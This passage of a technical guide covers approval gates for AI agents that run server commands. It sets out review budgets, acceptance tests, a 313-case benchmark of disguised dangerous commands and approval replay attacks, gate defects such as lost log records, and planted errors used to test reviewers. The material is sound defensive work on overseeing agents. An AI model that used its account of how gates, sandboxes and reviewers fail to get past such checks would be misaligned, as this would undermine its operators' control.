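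The backend can close much of this gap if each step in the plan is an action request with fixed values. It can then build the payload for the log deletion straight away and show the 412 files in the plan. If a later step depends on an earlier result, the plan can set a limit instead of a fixed value. Any request outside the plan needs its own approval. High-tier steps should still get their own card just before they run, because the facts may have changed after an hour of earlier steps.

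### Limits on requests and unanswered cards

Even with good tiers, a faulty or manipulated agent can send too many requests. A cap on pending cards limits how many the reviewer faces at once. For example, the backend might allow three per agent and reject further requests until one is answered. It should count cards by agent, not by session, so that a restart doesn't reset the total. It should also reserve a place for urgent requests, because three trivial cards could otherwise delay an important repair.

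The backend can merge requests with the same user message, operation and values. If the new manifest contains even one more file, the backend should withdraw the old card and show a new one, because the reviewer may already have read the old list. After a refusal, the backend can reject the same request for the rest of the task without asking again. Limits like these reduced flooding in simulations but didn't stop it.

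If nobody answers an approval request, it should expire and the command shouldn't run. AWS recommends setting a time limit, then passing the request to another reviewer or blocking it. Without a limit, the agent may wait forever. The record should distinguish "no answer" from "refused", since many unanswered requests point to a staffing problem.

Refusing commands by default can also cause harm. If the disk fills up at 03:00 while the reviewer is asleep, the billing service may stop. Two solutions are an on-call reviewer and standing permission for a small, safe step that keeps the service running until morning.

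### Two budgets for 200 commands

Suppose the maintenance agent requests 200 commands in a day:

| Kind of command | Number |
|---|---|
| Reads with confidential data masked | 130 |
| Reversible changes in the agent's workspace | 46 |
| Restarts of live services | 12 |
| Irreversible deletions of old logs | 8 |
| Operations that need two reviewers | 3 |
| Operations on the refusal list | 1 |

This mix is an assumption. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reports that only 0.8% of 998,481 tool calls appeared irreversible. At that rate, one or two commands in 200 would be irreversible. The assumed day has 12 because this agent's job includes deleting logs. The study relied on Claude to judge which calls were irreversible, and some of the actions may have been simulated.

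People review every change under a wide budget. Under a narrow one, workspace changes run automatically, and standing permissions cover 9 of the restarts and 6 of the log deletions. An operation with two reviewers counts as two cards. The reading times assume 33.2 seconds per card, the median for the most complete interface in Hossain and colleagues' study.

| | Wide budget | Narrow budget |
|---|---|---|
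| Cards | 72 | 11 |
| Reading time | 40 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Commands that run without individual review | 130 | 191 |
| Risks left unreviewed | A read exposes data that the masking missed, or brings planted instructions to the model | The same, plus a workspace edit with a delayed effect, a restart at a bad moment, or a permitted deletion that the user didn't want |

The narrow budget is safer only if the remaining cards cover enough of the harm and people review them more carefully. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of harmful commands when they see 11 cards and 30% when they see 72, and that read-only commands cause no harm. The narrow budget then prevents more harm if more than half of the severity-weighted harm comes from the eight operations that people still review. That seems likely when those operations include live database changes and messages to other companies. It is less likely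 if other programs run files from the agent's workspace, because a seemingly reversible edit there could damage a live service. The backend should therefore treat any file that a live service or scheduled job uses as outside the workspace, even if it is in the agent's folder.

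## Testing the gate before relying on it

A broken approval gate often looks like a working one. If it accepts the same approval twice, the log shows two ordinary approved commands, and if it stops recording some commands, nobody notices the missing entries. Reading the design rarely reveals these faults, so a developer has to run the gate and try to make it fail.

### An acceptance test in five steps

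The test needs a disposable copy of the server, with decoy files in place of the real logs. When Jing ran attack commands without a sandbox, two of them reached the live system and deleted a protected file, which Jing had to restore.

| Step | What the tester does | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Permitted work | Sends and approves a correct request for every operation, at both ends of each permitted range | The right files disappear and all the others remain |
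| 2. Malformed requests | Sends an unknown operation, a missing field, an extra field, a service that doesn't exist, and a service that the agent may not touch | The backend refuses each one and gives the right reason |
| 3. Bad approvals | Changes a path, a setting or a script after approval; lets an approval expire; uses one approval twice | Only the first use of an unchanged, current approval runs |
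| 4. Missing parts | Removes the policy, makes the log unwritable, leaves a card unanswered | Nothing runs |
| 5. Outcome | Compares the record with the disk, including after killing the process halfway | They agree, or the record gives the outcome as unknown |

The test starts with permitted work because a gate that refuses everything would pass the next three steps. The reason for each refusal also matters. If the backend responds to a request containing an extra field with "no matching files", the schema check did not reject the field, and the same request would go through if there were files to delete.

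Sending the same approval twice in a row is not enough to test that it works only once. *KedgeFlow* (2026), a control system for company agents, also includes tests in which two processes present an approval at the same moment, or an agent repeats a request after losing the reply. Another test uses a deliberately lax policy, under which an unwanted action obtained a valid approval and ran, because binding only keeps the approved action unchanged. The tester therefore also needs well-formed, correctly approved requests that the company's policy should forbid.

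For the fourth step, *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) says to write the log record before sending the action on, and to treat a failed write as a refusal. According to UT Austin's slides, an unavailable operator must never count as permission. If the company wants an emergency route, that route should require stronger proof of identity and more logging than the normal one, and someone should review each use afterwards.

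An out-of-date policy is harder to notice than a missing one. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026), two policy engines (programs that answer "allow" or "deny") received an order withdrawing a permission, and together they refused all 225 test calls. The researchers then cut off updates to one engine and repeated the test. That engine still had the old policy, so it allowed all 112 calls sent to it, and every one took effect. A tester should also cut off policy updates to the gate and check that it refuses once its copy of the policy passes a fixed age.

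The last step compares the record with the server, because neither the agent's report nor the backend's log proves what happened. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) separates four facts that a single "success" can combine: the action was eligible to run, it ran, someone observed the outcome, and the outcome was acceptable. In the log task, `rm` might run correctly and remove all 412 file names but leave the disk full. Linux keeps a deleted file's contents for as long as a program has the file open, and the billing service may have some of them open. The record should therefore give the free space the backend measured afterwards, rather than repeat the 18.6 GB on the card.

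### Jing's benchmark of 313 cases

Jing's September 2026 study is the most detailed published test of this kind of gate. The system has 1,635 lines of Python and a 17-rule policy, and accepts both raw command text and structured requests. The 313 test cases fall into five groups: 54 normal tasks, 74 plainly dangerous operations, 122 dangerous operations written in forms a text rule might not recognise, 31 attacks on approvals, and 32 faults such as a missing policy.

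Jing ran the cases against eight variants of the system. The main measure, effective attack success, is the share of the disguised operations that a variant permitted. It excludes five operations that could never have run, leaving 117.

| Variant | Attacks permitted | Share (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution, no gate | 115 of 117 | 98.3% (94.0–99.5%) |
| Gate that checks the command's text | 51 of 117 | 43.6% (35.0–52.6%) |
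| Full policy layer | 36 of 117 | 30.8% (23.1–39.6%) |
| Full policy layer with byte verification | 36 of 117 | 30.8% (23.1–39.6%) |
| The same with an operating-system sandbox | 9 of 117 | 7.7% (4.1–14.0%) |

The other three variants were an old control version, an intermediate one, and one that took only structured requests.

The sandbox accounts for the whole drop from 30.8% to 7.7%, since nothing else changed between those two variants. A supplier who quoted only the final figure would be crediting the gate with protection that the operating system provides, and a customer who installed the gate without the sandbox would get much weaker protection.

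Byte verification, which checks a staged file again just before it runs, was meant for the attacks on approvals. It raised the number blocked from 19 to 28 of the 31 cases (61.3% to 90.3%) but made no difference to the disguised operations. Making each approval valid for a single use raised the share of blocked replays from 77.8% to 100%.

Six of the 54 normal tasks were refused (11.1%, with an interval from 5.2% to 22.2%), none because of the policy layer. That layer allowed work in both the project folder and the temporary folder, but the sandbox allowed writing only in the session's working directory, so some tasks passed the gate and then failed. Jing first counted 11 refusals, but 5 came from a mistake in the sandbox model, which had treated reading as writing.

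The gate also refused in only 28 of the 32 cases where a part was broken (87.5%). The measured rate fell to 81.2% at one point because a code change stopped one simulated fault from taking effect. A tester who removes the policy file should therefore confirm that the gate was reading that file.

### Four defects that design review missed

The first defect in Jing's system was an undefined variable that made two kinds of structured request fail every time. The program turned the error into a refusal, so the system seemed stricter when part of it was broken. In attack tests alone, these refusals would have counted as successes, but the first step of the acceptance test would expose the defect.

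The second defect was in the log. Jing's main run handled one case at a time and recorded everything. When several processes wrote at once, the log lost 9.66% of records with two writers, 21.93% with four and 31.32% with eight. Another 12 lines were damaged, and the program that read the log skipped damaged lines without reporting them. Adding a lock so that only one process could write at a time, and forcing each record onto the disk, cut the loss to zero in every test with up to eight writers, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. Lost records can spoil an investigation, and they could also make a used approval look new, because Jing's system checks the log to see whether an approval has been used.

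The other two defects were failures of binding. The first, mentioned earlier, let a file run even if it had changed after approval. In an end-to-end test with seven altered files, two deleted a decoy. After the fix, none of the seven ran. The second defect let an approval work more than once. It didn't show up in the overall results because each replay looked like an ordinary permitted command, and Jing noticed it only by presenting a used approval again.

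Each of these tests executed something and then checked the result. A test that checked only the gate's decision would not have detected that the decoy was deleted.

### What the benchmark leaves open

Jing's results provide little evidence about the design in which backend code builds every command. Most of the attacks were raw command text, and only 18 could be expressed as structured requests. Of those 18, 4 got through, a rate of 22.2% with an interval from 9.0% to 45.2%. That interval includes the text gate's rate of 43.6%, so the benchmark can't establish that structured requests are safer. The case for them still rests on the argument that a closed list leaves the model less to choose.

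The benchmark also doesn't measure how well reviewers judge commands. When the gate referred a command to a person, Jing counted it as executed. That is sensible for an agent that might approve its own requests, but it means that the 7.7% is roughly what would get through if the reviewer approved every card. The same rule distorts a comparison with three language models that Jing had told to seek approval before doing anything dangerous. By Jing's count, each permitted between 53 and 59 of 59 disguised operations, but Jing counted a command as permitted even if the model asked for approval as instructed.

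The 7.7% sandbox figure comes from a model of the sandbox's behaviour. Jing later ran the relevant commands against the real sandbox, and 5 of 66 (7.6%) took effect. The close match is mostly a coincidence, because the model had predicted five entirely different commands. One of the five that took effect was a deletion on a different disk volume, which the sandbox allowed and reported as successful, even though it refused writes outside the workspace everywhere. This is worrying for anyone who deletes logs. A tester who tried only writes would have concluded that the sandbox worked, so deletions need their own test on every volume that the account can reach.

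This is a preprint by one independent researcher, who wrote the system, the policy and the attacks and ran them on one Windows machine. The percentages may therefore not carry over to another gate. The reported defects are more useful to other developers, because almost any implementation could lose a log record or allow an approval to be reused.

### Planted errors for reviewers

Software tests don't cover the person who approves the commands. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) recommends planting forbidden or ambiguous proposals among the real ones and measuring correct refusals, decision time and workload. Anthropic did this once with each of the 1,053 testers in its study.

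Other industries routinely test whether their checks work. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, point out that the US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto its screeners' X-ray feeds, and that clinical laboratories must process samples whose correct results they don't know. They found no published test of this kind for the people at AI companies who review what AI monitors flag.

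For the log card, the backend could create a test by taking a real past request and changing one thing. For example, the card might show 3 days when the user asked for 30, or the manifest might include another service's files. The error must be visible on the card, because otherwise the test can't show whether the reviewer read it carefully. The backend marks the payload as a test, and `execute` stops before running it. The code for this mark is new and might fail, so the payload should point only at decoy files. The reviewer learns what the error was immediately after deciding.

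Planted cards have to look ordinary. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) warn in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that artificial-looking images may make threat image projection less effective at airports. A planted log card that always arrives on a Monday, or names an unfamiliar agent, would have the same weakness.

The tester should also count how many harmless cards each reviewer refuses, since someone who refuses everything catches every planted error. It also helps to ask reviewers for a reason, because a long decision time or a click on "show all paths" doesn't prove that they looked in the right place. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervising a coding agent made extra checks in 33 of 36 first-round tasks, but they checked something relevant to the defect in only 18.

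Planting errors can improve reviewing as well as measure it. People miss more targets when targets are rare. In Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, students searched for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in a tenth of ordinary trials. They found more of these when the researchers mixed in 50 extra trials that each contained a T and showed the answer afterwards. When there were two kinds of target, students improved mainly at finding the kind that the researchers planted more often. If a company's planted errors are all wrong services, its reviewers may learn to read the service line and skip the dates.

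Finding letters is much simpler than judging a command, so the benefit may not be the same size for command review. Planted trials were also frequent, at one in six. To match that rate, a reviewer with 11 real cards a day would need about two planted ones as well. If the extra cards do raise attention, the measured catch rate applies only while the planting continues. Pistillo and colleagues add that such tests probably overstate real detection, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

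They also propose planting flaws across all of an agent's activity, including the part that no person sees. For the log agent, this means inserting some of the wrong requests before the tier rules run. Suppose the tester plants 40 there, the rules send 30 to a reviewer, and the reviewer catches 27. The reviewer caught 90% of the wrong requests they saw, but the gate stopped only 67.5% of those planted.

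### Reading small samples

A test without failures doesn't show that failures are impossible. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 60 trials, the bound is 4.9%. Drug safety researchers use a shortcut called the rule of three, which *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* gives as 3/*n*. For 60 trials, the rule gives 5%.

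| Trials, none of which failed | Upper 95% bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A program can run 3,000 trials overnight, but they have to differ. Repeating one malformed request helps only with faults that depend on timing, such as two processes using one approval, because the backend is otherwise deterministic. The tester must also be able to detect a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* makes this point about drugs, where a report of "no events" depends on how thoroughly someone looked.

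Reviewers make some mistakes, so their results need an interval with two ends. If a reviewer catches 27 of 30 planted errors, the usual textbook approximation gives 79% to 101%, which is impossible at the top. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that this approximation fails on small samples and recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. With a catch rate of *q* in *n* trials and *z* = 1.96, the Wilson interval is:

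(*q* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 27 of 30, this gives about 74% to 97%. A colleague who catches 24 of 30 gets 63% to 90%, so the company has little reason to call either the better reviewer. With 300 planted errors and the same 90% catch rate, the range would narrow to 86% to 93%, but at one planted error per working day, even the first 30 take six weeks. Pooling results from several reviewers is quicker, though it can hide one person who approves everything. With very few cases, it is better to report only the counts. The statistics package in Arawjo (2026), *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives no statistics below 15 items.

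### Evidence to ask a supplier for

| Ask for | Why a weaker answer isn't enough |
|---|---|
| Results for the exact version and settings on sale | A fix or a fault may have arrived since the last test |
| Success on permitted work, from the same run as the attack results | A gate that refuses everything has perfect attack results |
| Raw counts for every test, such as 9 of 117 | A percentage hides a sample of 18 |
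| The rule for counting requests that went to a person | "Blocked" may mean "shown to someone who might approve it" |
| Tests that change the payload and its scripts after approval, let an approval expire, and use one twice, including at the same moment | A test with one process can't reveal a race between two |
| Tests with the policy missing or out of date, the log unwritable and the reviewer absent, with proof that each fault took effect | A simulated fault can stop working unnoticed |
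| The state of the test system before and after each case | A log entry or a success message may be wrong |
| The number of log records lost with several processes writing at once | A complete log from a one-at-a-time test proves little |
| Results with and without the sandbox, with deletions tested separately | The customer's sandbox may be different or absent |
| Catches, wrong refusals and decision times for planted errors, from people using the real card | A high approval rate doesn't show that anyone reads the cards |
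| A list of defects found so far, with the test that now catches each one | "No known defects" may mean that nobody looked |
| The names of those who wrote the policy and the tests, and permission to run new ones | An author's own tests tend to cover the failures that the author thought of |
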